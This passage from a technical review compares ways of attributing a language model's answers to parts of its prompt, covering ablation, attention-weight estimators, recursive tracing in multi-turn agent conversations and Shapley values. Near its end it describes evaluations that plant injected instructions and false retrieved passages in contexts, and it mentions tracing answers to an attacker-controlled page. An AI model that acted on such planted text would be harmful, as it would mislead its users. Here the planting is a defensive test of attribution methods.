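Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared coefficients trained on the dataset being tested with coefficients trained on a general dataset. For answers based on a context, the general dataset was the instructions in Dolly 15k that came with a context. For answers based on the model's own reasoning, it was AGIEval, which contains reasoning problems in law, logic and mathematics.

The general coefficients did about as well as the task-specific ones on both the top-5 drop and the LDS. The AGIEval result is more surprising because one of the two test datasets consists of opinion questions on world affairs, which have no correct answer. The football example also illustrates this transfer, since the coefficients learned from Dolly 15k put the most weight on the head attending to Rackers' field goals, although the question came from another dataset.

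The main comparison averages over four datasets for contexts and two for reasoning, so a good result on one dataset could hide a poor result on another. Both general collections are also varied, so neither setting tests how well an attributor trained on one narrow kind of text, such as news summaries, works on answers about something quite different.

### From mathematics to documents

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, an April 2026 preprint, tests training on narrow datasets, with images in place of text. The models take an image and generate long reasoning before answering. The method groups similar-looking parts of the image into regions, usually 16 to 128, and treats each region as a source. Like AT2, it learns one weight per attention head and uses these weights to predict how much the log-probability of a reasoning step drops when a region is masked.

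The researchers trained separate estimators on mathematics problems, science questions, scanned documents, code-writing tasks and everyday photographs, and tested each one on all five. The table gives the LDS of these estimators and of methods that need no training, for three of the categories with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

| Attributor | Mathematics | Science | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
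| Trained on science | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Trained on documents | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Trained on all five categories | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gradient with respect to the image | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Average attention | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The researchers report that most transfers keep 75 to 90 percent of the LDS that an estimator reaches on its own category. These percentages make transfer look better than it is, because random scores already get an LDS of about 0.3. Above that baseline, the mathematics estimator keeps 81 percent of the possible gain on science but only 58 percent on documents. The researchers attribute the difference to layout, since mathematics and science problems both use diagrams while documents consist of dense text and tables. The three other models show the same pattern.

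Every transferred estimator beat average attention, but none of the six transfers in the table reached the LDS of the plain gradient. The gradient takes more than a hundred times as long to compute, so a user might accept the estimator's lower LDS. But the estimator's advantage over older methods depends on having suitable training data.

Training on varied data largely solves the problem. An estimator trained on 400 examples from each of the five categories averaged 0.72 across them, the same as the average for the five specialized estimators, each tested on its own category. Variety may also be why Dolly 15k and AGIEval worked as training data for AT2.

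The researchers also applied an estimator to radiology images without retraining it. Its LDS was 0.67, compared with 0.41 for average attention and 0.66 for AttnLRP, the form of relevance propagation described earlier. They say the estimator was trained only on natural images. But if it was the default estimator, its training set also included charts, diagrams and scanned documents, so the shift to medical scans was smaller than their description suggests.

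A less obvious shift from the training data is from right answers to wrong ones. The researchers trained the estimator only on examples that the model had answered correctly. The match between predicted and measured ablation effects stayed stable throughout correct reasoning, but got worse about a fifth of the way through incorrect reasoning. They propose using this drop as an early warning that the model is going wrong. It could also mean that the estimator works less well on a kind of reasoning missing from its training data, and they concede that it may be less well calibrated there. This matters because people often ask what shaped an answer when the answer is wrong.

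### How many examples a new estimator needs

If existing weights transfer badly, a user can train new ones. The researchers varied the number of training examples and compared each resulting estimator with one trained on 10,000.

| Training examples | Share of the performance with 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 65.4% |
| 500 | 82.1% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% |
| 2,000 | 98.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% |

They conclude that roughly 500 to 2,000 examples are enough. Training on 500 loses almost a fifth of the performance, so 1,000 seems a safer minimum. The table also makes small training sets look better than they are. If its percentages refer to LDS, 100 examples would give about 0.48, not far above the 0.40 that average attention gets with no training.

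As with AT2, few examples suffice because there is only one weight per head, about 800 to 1,200 in total. Training on 500 examples with 32 ablations each takes 16,000 model runs, or two to four hours on one GPU. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network that had 256 times as many parameters raised the explained share of variation in ablation effects only from 0.65 to 0.67. The estimator's simplicity therefore doesn't seem to be the problem.

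### From tokens to sentences

AT2's good results on sentences came from coefficients trained by ablating individual tokens. In training, each token stays in the prompt with probability one half. If a reader needs three particular tokens in one sentence of the council notice to learn the date, all three remain in only one ablation out of eight on average. If whole sentences are kept or removed with the same probability, the date is readable in half of the ablations. The coefficients are therefore trained on prompts full of gaps but used to predict the effects of removing whole sentences.

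This difference can matter because tokens interact, so their effects don't simply add up as their AT2 scores do. The good results on sentences are evidence that these interactions do limited harm, but measuring how much the change reduces accuracy would require a second set of coefficients trained on sentences. The earlier experiment that removed irrelevant HotpotQA passages offers only indirect evidence about whole passages.

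### Another model

AT2's coefficients refer to heads by their position in one model, and a head's position doesn't determine what it does. In the earlier example with three heads, only head 1 was useful, so the coefficients were (1, 0, 0). Swapping heads 1 and 3, along with all their parameters, leaves the model's answers unchanged. But the coefficient of 1 now applies to the old head 3, whose attention is 0.02 on the council notice, 0.24 on the biography and 0.74 on the walking guide, so the guide ranks first. Two separately trained models differ by far more than this swap, so there is little reason to expect coefficients learned on one to work on the other.

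*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* gives two conditions for moving an estimator between models. Both models must have the same number of layers and heads, and both must connect text to the image at similar depths. The swapped heads meet both conditions, but the transfer still fails, so the conditions aren't sufficient. The researchers didn't test transfer between models themselves. Their appendix section "Cross-Model Generalization" instead repeats the test between task categories on three more models, each with its own estimator. Elsewhere they call transfer between models impractical without retraining.

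They did find that all four models had their largest weights in the early to middle layers. That might help someone choose where to start training on a fifth model, but it doesn't identify the useful heads within a layer. Even the depth of the largest weights varied among Cohen-Wang and colleagues' models. Reusing coefficients would be more likely to work on a fine-tuned version of the same model, since fine-tuning usually keeps the heads in place, but neither group tested this.

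### Conversations with many turns

In a long conversation, an answer often depends on something the model wrote earlier, which itself depended on something the user said. Suppose a user pastes the council notice, the assistant replies that the Tellmouth Bridge opened in 1934, and the user asks for the year again ten turns later. The assistant's earlier reply already contains the date, so the model can answer with little attention to the notice. Removing the notice and keeping the reply would also barely change the answer.

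Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this provenance collapse in *Tokengeist*. In their example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on an earlier turn in which the assistant judged the customer eligible, based on the customer's health reason and an insurance record it had looked up using the customer's ID. A single pass of attribution gave the highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance.

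Tokengeist repeats the attribution instead. Starting from one claim, an attributor scores every earlier sentence, and each turn gets the score of its best sentence. The method then follows the three highest-scored turns:

- If the turn is a user message or the system prompt, tracing stops there.
- If the turn is a tool's output, tracing jumps to the assistant turn that called the tool.
- If the assistant wrote the turn, the attributor explains that whole turn from the text before it, and the process repeats, up to eight steps back.

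At the end, the method drops any link that scores less than 85 percent of the strongest link from the same turn.

Any attributor can do the scoring. Tang and colleagues used AT2's published coefficients without retraining them, so the AT2 results also test how well they transfer to agents' conversations. Their benchmark, MTCABench, contains 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in ConFETTI, a set of tool-using dialogues, and TauBench, which simulates customer service for airlines and shops. The longest chain from a claim back to its origin has 17 steps.

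Source recall is the share of original sources that a method finds, and edge F1 rates the links it draws between turns. Each cell below gives the percentages for a single pass, then for recursive tracing, averaged over four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each.

| Attributor | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
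| Average attention | 33.7 → 91.9 | 15.4 → 86.9 | 38.4 → 70.3 | 18.8 → 52.5 |
| AT2 | 39.1 → 92.5 | 19.9 → 86.2 | 40.2 → 72.4 | 18.1 → 54.5 |
| ContextCite | 39.1 → 83.9 | 24.0 → 78.2 | 38.1 → 65.8 | 17.1 → 48.6 |

Depending on the model, average attention found 11 to 38 percent of the original sources in a single pass and 82 to 94 percent with recursive tracing. AT2 found 16 to 45 percent in a single pass and 80 to 93 percent with recursive tracing.

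A single pass fails here even when its scores agree with ablation. ContextCite measures ablation effects on the conversation it explains, and it also missed most of the original sources. While the assistant's restatement stays in the prompt, the original source has little direct effect on the output. Low recall in a single pass therefore doesn't show that AT2's coefficients failed to transfer.

### Did the training help?

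AT2 clearly beat average attention in the single-prompt tests, but most of that lead disappears here. With recursive tracing on TauBench, AT2's edge F1 was 3 to 9 points higher than average attention's for three of the models but 12 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B.

A second experiment was even less favorable to AT2. GPT-4.1 had written the assistant's turns in TauBench, so the attention scores came from a different model reading them. Tang and colleagues therefore had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each rewrite the assistant's turns in both sets of conversations, and kept only the claims whose whole chain the model had written itself. This is closer to AT2's intended use, in which a model explains its own text. Average attention beat AT2 on edge F1 in all four comparisons, by about 2 to 12 points.

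The benchmark doesn't measure ablation effects, so we can't conclude from these results that AT2 predicts them badly in conversations. ContextCite also scored lower than average attention on most measures, but its estimate was probably noisy, because Tang and colleagues fitted it to 64 ablations per call and the median ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences. Testing whether AT2's coefficients transfer would require removing random sentences from these conversations and computing the LDS of AT2 and of average attention.

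The choice of attributor also matters less for reaching the original source than it appears from the table. A method that only compares the meanings of sentences, without using the model's internals, reached 81 percent source recall on ConFETTI and 77 percent on TauBench when Tang and colleagues applied it recursively. Its edge F1 was much worse, at 37 and 15 percent, so the choice of attributor matters more for finding the right intermediate steps.

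Part of the gain in edge F1 also comes from the fixed rule that links a tool's output to the call that produced it. Adding only this rule to a single pass of AT2 raised its edge F1 on ConFETTI from 40.2 to 58.5, which is more than half of the total gain.

Source recall is also odd in that it counts only the turns at the very start of a chain. In the airline example, the insurance record contains the decisive fact, but the record depends on a lookup, which depends on the customer's ID. An attributor that found the record but missed the message with the ID would get no credit for the record under source recall, though it would under the scores for turns and links.

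Tang and colleagues argue that the number of steps to a source explains the failures of a single pass better than the number of turns does. Their figures support this less clearly than they claim. On ConFETTI, a single pass of average attention found 65 percent of sources one step back and at most four turns away. It found 30 percent of sources two or three steps back and also at most four turns away, and 32 percent of sources one step back but at least ten turns away, so the two drops are almost equal. They also cite a much larger drop, to zero, for sources at least four steps back and at most four turns away, but they describe that group as too small to draw conclusions from. Recursive tracing helps in either case, since each pass has to reach back only a short way.

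### Who made the reference graphs

The reference for all these scores is a graph of which turns each claim depends on. GPT-5.4 chose the claims, and four OpenAI models each drew graphs tracing them to their sources. A majority vote among the models' graphs decided most of the final versions. Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and accepted 95 as correct or as having only minor problems. One researcher also judged 52 difficult or borderline cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph.

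People reviewed 100 graphs from GPT-5.4's first attempt, not from the final set. Nearly 19 percent of the first-attempt graphs had formal defects, such as a quotation that didn't appear in the turn it cited, and the final set has none. The final graphs are probably better than the ones people reviewed, but no one measured their accuracy the same way.

The instructions told the annotating models to include an earlier turn only if the later one would be wrong or incomplete without it. The models applied this counterfactual criterion by reading the transcript, without rerunning anything. Tang and colleagues say their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causes. The reference annotations are therefore closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution.

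### What nobody in these studies tested

The largest model in any of these experiments has about 9 billion parameters, so they provide no evidence about large frontier models. AT2 needs access to attention weights, which companies that offer models only through an API don't provide. Tang and colleagues get around this by having a small open model read a closed model's transcript, but the scores then describe the small model rather than the closed one. The image researchers point out that their scoring time depends on the number of layers and heads, not on a model's total size, but this doesn't show whether the scores would be as accurate on a larger model.

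The tests also lack very long prompts. TauBench's prompts average about 7,000 tokens and never exceed 12,500, while many current models accept hundreds of thousands. The image researchers found no steady loss of accuracy as the response grew from a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, but that doesn't show how accuracy changes with prompt length. A head that singles out the right passage in a short context may not do so when attention is spread over a hundred times as many tokens.

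No one changed the removal method between training and testing either. AT2 and the image estimator were both trained and tested with masking. This may favor attention-based attributors, because a mask acts directly on the attention weights they take as input. Unlike masking, deletion also shifts the remaining text, which the coefficients were not trained to handle.

This would be easy to check. Someone could keep the coefficients fixed, delete random sets of sentences from about a hundred prompts, and compare the resulting LDS with the one from masking. The comparison would also need a linear model fitted to a different set of deletions from the same prompts, in case the effects of deletion are harder for any additive score to predict than those of masking.

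## When does ablation misstate what a model used?

The scores reported for AT2, AttriBoT and average attention all depend on treating the effect of removing text as the correct answer. The main argument for doing so comes from how Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence: tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially change what it generates. Ablation measures influence in this sense directly, because it removes the tokens and records the change.

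Ablation also needs no annotator, and unlike an annotator's label, its result depends on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note in *ContextCite* that the citations a model writes are hard to validate, but anyone who can run the model can check whether removing a source changes the response.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, show that an expert's annotation can miss a large difference between models. Their models process heart ultrasound videos, not text, and estimate what share of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Researchers usually judge an explanation of such a model by how far the highlighted region overlaps with an expert's outline of the ventricle. Two models looked similar by that test, at 3.55 and 4.20 times the overlap expected by chance. Han and Kim then replaced the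 ventricle with pixels from elsewhere in the scan, and did the same to a control region of equal size. Replacing the ventricle changed one model's estimate twice as much as replacing the control region, and the other's six times as much. The expert's outline could not show this difference because it is the same for both models.

When people say a model used a passage, they usually mean that it took information from that passage when it wrote the answer. Ablation can misstate use in this sense, even when there are only two passages. It can never do so if "used" only means that removing the passage would change the output.

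### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose passages P and Q both give the year the bridge opened.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the answer | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.90 | – |
| P only | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Q only | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| neither | 0.10 | 2.20 |

Removing either passage alone has an effect of 0.02, far below ContextCite's threshold of a factor of two, but removing both makes the answer nine times less likely. The two individual effects add up to about 2 percent of the joint effect, and the remaining 2.15 or so appears only when both passages are removed.

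Retrieval systems make this situation likely because they fetch passages that match the same question. Trinh and colleagues gave models six segments of text for each cybersecurity question, all chosen for relevance. When Qwen3-32B read only the segment that ContextCite scored highest, it recovered 57 percent of the accuracy that the full context added. Removing that segment from the full context lost only 7 percent. They interpret this kind of pattern as a sign that the remaining segments supply the same information. A fact that an assistant restates later in a conversation has the same effect.

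The 0.02 is correct for leave-one-out ablation, because deleting P alone leaves the response almost unchanged. Ablation can also remove P and Q together, which gives the 2.20, but someone has to know which sources to remove together. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples.

Even ablating every combination of passages can't always show which passage a model used. One model's attention heads might copy the date from P and turn to Q only when P is missing, while another model's heads read both passages equally, and both models could produce exactly the four probabilities above. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the date came from a trusted page or from the copy on a page that an attacker controls, but not to someone who only wants to know what would change the answer.

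### What random removals recover

ContextCite and AT2 remove random groups of sources, which helps because Q is absent in half of the tests of P. The probabilities are 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with only one and 0.10 with neither, or 2.20, 1.99 and −2.20 in log-odds. Adding P raises the log-odds by 0.20 when Q is present and by 4.19 when Q is absent. The average is 2.20, so a linear model fitted to all four combinations gives P and Q a weight of 2.20 each. Both passages now count as influential, as the two copies of the council notice did with AT2.

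The predictions are still poor.

| Passages in the prompt | Actual probability | Probability from the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| one of them | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The fitted model predicts that removing one passage would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.73, but it actually falls from 0.90 to 0.88. This is the limitation of additive scores described earlier, and running more ablations doesn't remove it.

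The improvement also shrinks as the number of copies grows. Suppose ten passages state the date and any one of them is sufficient. A given passage then makes a difference only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one random ablation out of 512, so its average effect is about 0.008. A set of 32 random ablations has only a 3 percent chance of including one where all ten are missing. Otherwise, the answer stays likely throughout and the fitted weights are close to zero. Those weights would imply that nothing in the context influenced the answer, although ten passages stated it.

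One remedy is to remove more text. If each source is kept with a probability of one tenth, all ten copies are missing in about a third of the ablations. But if an answer depends on two different sentences, only one ablation in a hundred would keep both. Another remedy is to group the passages that state the same fact and treat them as one source, which would get the full 2.20. But then someone, or another model, has to judge which passages mean the same thing, and ablation was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

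### Deleting, masking and replacing

Researchers also disagree about what counts as removal. Liaw and colleagues write that there is "no consensus" on how to reduce the influence of a source in a context. They define the leave-one-out value as the result without a token but compute it by masking attention, as if the two operations were interchangeable.

Deleting a passage may leave one that begins "She also designed" directly after a passage about somebody else. Masking a passage normally keeps the later text at its old position, which leaves a gap of several hundred tokens in the prompt. Few models have been trained on many prompts with such gaps.

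Even two ways of ablating the same tokens inside an attention head can give different results. One subtracts the tokens' contribution to the head's output and leaves everything else unchanged. The other masks the tokens, which also redistributes the head's attention over the remaining tokens. In the earlier example of a single head attending to three passages, subtracting the walking guide's contribution lowers the output by 0.55, while masking the guide raises it by 1.65.

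*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) makes a small comparison of deletion and masking on four real models. It cuts off text-copying heads from a passage at the start of the prompt, either by deleting that passage's contributions or by blocking attention to it, and measures the change in the raw score of the correct answer. With a relevant passage, the changes from deleting and blocking, respectively, were −0.080 and −0.068, −0.088 and −0.075, −0.139 and −0.133, and −0.015 and +0.003. The two operations agree well where the effect is large but differ in sign where it is close to zero. Because the test covers only some heads, it is weak evidence about how deleting a whole passage compares with masking it.

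Han and Kim found that design had a much larger effect. Experts had outlined the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames in each video, so the obvious test was to replace it in those two. For one of the models, this moved the estimate of the heart's output no more than replacing a control region did (a ratio of 0.95). When they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, the ratio was 2.0. The model could make its estimate from the 30 untouched frames, so this is the redundancy problem again. Someone who tested only the two outlined frames would have concluded that the model ignored the ventricle.

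They also ran the measurement twice with freshly drawn replacement pixels and control regions, and computed

reliability = Cov(*A*, *B*) / Var((*A* + *B*) / 2)

where *A* and *B* are the results of the two runs. A value of 1 would mean that the random choices made no difference, and they got 0.90 to 0.98. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ablation results are mostly noise. But a badly designed ablation can be just as repeatable as a good one, so high reliability is no argument for one design over another.

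Han and Kim didn't set the pixels to zero, because a black patch in an ultrasound image is itself a signal. Deleting a passage from a prompt has similar side effects, since it changes the length of the context and which passages follow each other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models answer worse when the relevant evidence is in the middle of a long context. If the council notice is the sixth of ten passages, deleting any of the first five moves it towards the beginning. Part of the measured effect of deleting an irrelevant passage then comes from moving the notice. Following the ultrasound design, a researcher could replace P with an unrelated passage of the same length, do the same to an irrelevant passage, and subtract the second effect from the first.

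Defenders of ablation can also say that the decision at hand should determine which operation to use. Someone who plans to remove a page from a search index needs to know how the model responds to a prompt without that page, side effects included, and deletion measures exactly this. The disagreement between operations is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single number for what the model used and has no particular change in mind.

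### When the model makes up for what is missing

A model can also recover from the loss of part of its input. Garg and Beck damaged prompts for five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by deleting words, replacing them with function words such as "the", misspelling them, or inserting irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell steadily as they damaged more of the text, but the models still answered many damaged prompts correctly. When they copied activations from the undamaged run into the damaged one, the copies mattered most at the damaged words in early layers, at the undamaged words in later layers, and finally at the position where the model writes its answer.

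They protected the words that contained the answer, so the model wasn't recovering the evidence itself. This matters most when the sources are single words or tokens. A low ablation effect for a word may mean that the model ignored the word, or that it read the word but could have inferred it from its neighbors.

They also compared the true effect of the damage with a linear prediction from the undamaged state. The prediction error was several times larger for prompts the model got wrong than for prompts it recovered from. If this holds for removed passages, gradients will be least accurate for the removals that change an answer.

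Compensation is better documented inside models, where researchers call it self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

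To find backups, they measured the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and after removing the three main heads, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score computed from the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer separated the backups from the other heads, with an average AUC of 0.40.

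The same comparison would work for passages. Removing P lowers the log-probability by 0.02 if Q is present and by 2.17 if it isn't. One could remove the passage the model cited, remeasure the leave-one-out effects of the others, and look for any that have grown. For *n* passages this takes about *n* extra runs, far fewer than testing every pair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that removal switches a backup on. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They argue that an ablation of such a neuron is really a dose, whose size depends on the prompt:

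dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Here *v* is the value the ablation gives the neuron, *m* is the average of the neuron's values on a true statement and the matching false one, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the other statement.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0) / (−4) = −2, whereas swapping in the value from the false statement gives a dose of −1. If the two values were 6 and 5, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of −11. An experimenter who zeroes the neuron on every prompt therefore applies very different doses without controlling their size.

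They then changed the dose gradually and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. For doses between −1 and 1 the contributions followed straight lines:

contribution of a component = *c* + γ × dose

where *c* and γ are constants for that component. Of 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which makes the component a counterweight that pulls against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses left out of the fit, with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

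For a made-up counterweight with *c* = 1 and γ = −3, the contribution is −2 in the intact model and +1 at a dose of 0. If removing the main neuron's signal directly causes a loss of 5 points, the counterweight offsets 3 of them, and the ablation shows a loss of only 2. With *c* = 3, the same component would contribute nothing in the intact model and 3 at a dose of 0. It would look like a dormant backup that had become active, although it followed one line throughout. So the results from GPT-2 small and the dose account conflict less than they seem to. Ahmad and colleagues tested the same name-copying task and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

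Both accounts imply that ablation can understate what a component contributed. But both papers remove heads and neurons, not passages. The dose experiments also cover only the true-or-false and name-copying tasks, and they measure the model's preference at a single token in each. They don't show whether deleting a document triggers the same kind of compensation, or how large it would be.

Compensation is also less of a concern when ablation removes a passage. Removing three attention heads leaves a damaged model that would not be used in practice, but a prompt without passage P is usually an ordinary prompt, so any compensation is what the model would really have done without P. An estimate of the difference P made should therefore include compensation. Compensation is an error only when the goal is to measure how much of the present answer came through P.

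### When the model already knew the answer

Redundancy also occurs when a model learned the date in training, because its weights then hold a second copy. Trinh and colleagues deliberately created such copies by fine-tuning three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, which had also supplied three of each question's six segments. They then measured how closely the rankings of the segments before and after fine-tuning agreed, giving most weight to the top places. Four attributors scored between 0.34 and 0.56. Identical rankings would score close to 1 and two random orders of six segments about 0.3, so some of the rankings had little in common.

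They conclude that these attributors are unfaithful, because a segment that contributes to the answer should keep its score when the model also knows the fact. This doesn't follow if the score is meant to be contributive, because the fine-tuned model is a different model and may need the segment less. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say a context attribution method should attribute a statement to no part of the context when the model draws it from its training. By that standard, a lower score after fine-tuning is correct.

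The objection is right that a low score is hard to interpret. A score near zero can mean that the passage was irrelevant, that another passage duplicates it, or that the fact is stored in the model's weights. Running the model again with the whole context removed helps to distinguish these cases. In the example with P and Q, the probability falls to 0.10, so the answer depended on something in the context. If it had stayed at 0.88, the model could have produced the answer from its weights alone. Even then, it may have used the date in the passage in the original run, and editing the prompt cannot remove what is in the weights.

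### Training and testing on the same operation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues state that they use ablations as the ground truth for both training and evaluating AT2. Trinh and colleagues object that removal-based metrics favor methods built on the same kind of removal. The top-1 drop favors leave-one-out scores, and the LDS favors ContextCite. In Trinh and colleagues' tests on three models and three datasets, ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations, and AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop in six. Their alternative metric measures whether the model still answers correctly rather than the probability of the original response. But it still removes segments, so it only partly avoids the problem.

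It is reasonable to train and test AT2 on ablation, because it predicts the results of ablations on prompts it has never seen, and attention weights might not have been able to do that. Using the same operation for both matters for two narrower claims. The first is that AT2 is more faithful than gradients or average attention. Those methods never trained on masks, so they had no chance to adapt to the test. The second is that a high LDS shows what the model used, which is true only if ablation measures use.

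Researchers could test the first claim cleanly by changing the operation between training and testing. They could fit one set of AT2's coefficients to masked prompts and another to prompts with deleted text, then test both on masking, deletion, and replacement with unrelated text, which neither was fitted to. If each set beats average attention only on the operation it was fitted to, much of AT2's lead comes from the match between training and test. If both sets beat average attention on all three operations, the lead is not just a product of that match.

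The test should also vary how much text it removes. ContextCite and AT2 remove about half of the sources in each ablation, so a TyDi QA article of average length, with 166 sentences, usually keeps between 70 and 96 of them. A user who asks about one sentence wants to know the effect of removing it while the other 165 stay in place. Removing many sentences at once helps to expose duplicates, as the example with P and Q showed, but an attributor that predicts the results for half-empty prompts may do worse when only a few sentences are missing.

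Finally, the test should let the model answer again after the text is removed, because the original wording can become less probable while the content of the answer stays the same. Passing all of these tests would show that an attributor predicts the effect of removing text, however it is removed. To test whether the attributor also identifies the passage the model used, researchers need prompts where they know that passage from evidence other than removal.

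## Do other references rank attribution methods the same way?

Researchers have also checked attribution methods against human labels, text planted in the prompt, and passages that contradict each other or the model's memory. These references rank the methods differently. Leave-one-out effects do poorly on most of these tests, while attention does well on one and badly on another. Much of the disagreement arises because some of the references don't measure what changed the answer.

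### Shapley values

One alternative still uses ablation but handles redundant passages better. A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a source's average contribution over every order in which the sources could enter the prompt:

Shapley value of source *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(sources before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(sources before *i*)]

where *v* is the quantity to divide, here the log-probability of the response. In the earlier example, passages P and Q both state the date, and either one is enough for the answer.

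| Order of entry | P adds | Q adds |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 2.17 | 0.02 |
| Q, then P | 0.02 | 2.17 |
| Average | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Each passage gets 1.10, and the two values add up to 2.20, the effect of removing both. Leave-one-out gave each passage 0.02.

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions: the scores add up to the effect of removing all the sources, interchangeable sources get equal scores, a source that never changes anything gets zero, and a source's score for the sum of two quantities is the sum of its scores for each. In the bridge example, the leave-one-out effects summed to 1.13, although removing all three passages had an effect of 1.50. The Shapley values do sum to 1.50, with 1.25 for the council notice, 0.16 for the biography and 0.09 for the walking guide.

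Shapley values also shrink less than random-ablation effects when many passages state the same fact. When ten passages stated the date, the average effect of one passage in random ablations was about 0.008 in log-odds, while its Shapley value was 0.44. The Shapley value is larger because every order of adding passages starts from an empty prompt and so includes the step where the first copy is added.

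Shapley values for P and Q use the same four probabilities as any other ablation score, so they can't show which of the two the model read. Calculating them also requires testing every combination of sources, which is 64 for six passages and over a million for twenty, unless researchers estimate the values from a sample.

### Human labels

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, looked for a cheaper version that search companies could use to pay publishers for their contribution to an answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each passage supports each point. The value of a set of passages is then

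*v*(set) = average over key points of the highest support score in the set

Shapley values for this function can be computed just by sorting the passages by their support. Suppose three passages support the single key point at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. All three cover the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1. The two stronger passages split the next 0.4, and the strongest gets the last 0.3. The scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

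MaxShapley computes Shapley values from support scores and never runs the answering model with a passage removed. It is therefore a corroborative method, and it would credit the council notice even if the model had answered from memory.

Patel and colleagues checked MaxShapley against human labels and full Shapley values. For the labels, two annotators marked which of six passages were relevant to each of 295 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue (another set of questions that require combining documents) and MS MARCO. They agreed on 85 to 92 percent of labels before discussing the rest. If the annotators marked *K* passages, an attributor's score is the number of passages in both their list and its top *K*, divided by the number in either. With GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 on MuSiQue. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to sampled subsets, needed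 about 15 times as many tokens to get a similar score.

Leave-one-out did much worse, scoring 0.52 on HotpotQA when Patel and colleagues removed whole passages and 0.26 when they removed single sentences and averaged their effects within each passage. The second score is close to chance, since picking two passages at random when two of the six are relevant gives 0.24. These effects are coarser than a change in log-probability, though, because the model wrote a new answer after each removal and a language model graded it from 0 to 1. A removal that left the grade unchanged counted as no effect. Patel and colleagues left out attention and gradient scores because they assumed that a third party would see only the question, passages and answer.

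The full Shapley values use the same grades for all 64 subsets of the six passages. MaxShapley's ranking agreed with the full ranking at a Kendall's τ above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so the two put at least three quarters of pairs of passages in the same order, ignoring ties. Agreement was weaker on MS MARCO. MaxShapley used less than 6 percent of the tokens.

Full Shapley values are an unreliable reference here because the grades depend on wording. In one case, the model wrote two answers that both correctly identified a writer as a memoirist, and the grader gave one 0.3 and the other 1.0 in ten runs each. The prompts differed only by an irrelevant passage. With six passages, this comparison would add 0.7 / 30 ≈ 0.02 to the irrelevant passage's Shapley value, and several such differences could add up. Patel and colleagues set scores below 0.05 to zero for every method except MaxShapley.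 In one setting, this raised the τ between MaxShapley and the full values by 0.11.

MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the full Shapley values did on HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Patel and colleagues blame the unstable grades. Another likely reason is that the annotators and MaxShapley both judged whether a passage was relevant, while full Shapley values measure whether the model wrote a better answer with it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that human relevance and Shapley attribution are related but distinct. The closer match to human labels therefore doesn't show that MaxShapley better describes what the model did.

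### Planted text

Unlike human labels, a planted answer is a reference that depends on the model. A researcher inserts text stating a false answer into the context. If the model gives that answer and wouldn't have without the inserted text, the text must have caused it, so an attributor should trace the answer back to that text.

*AttnTrace* uses this test to compare attributors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In three datasets of long documents, the researchers inserted the same instruction five times and split each document into 100-word chunks. In the other three datasets, the model read 50 retrieved passages, and the researchers wrote five false ones for each question. Each attributor selected five chunks or passages, and the table gives the share that contained planted text.

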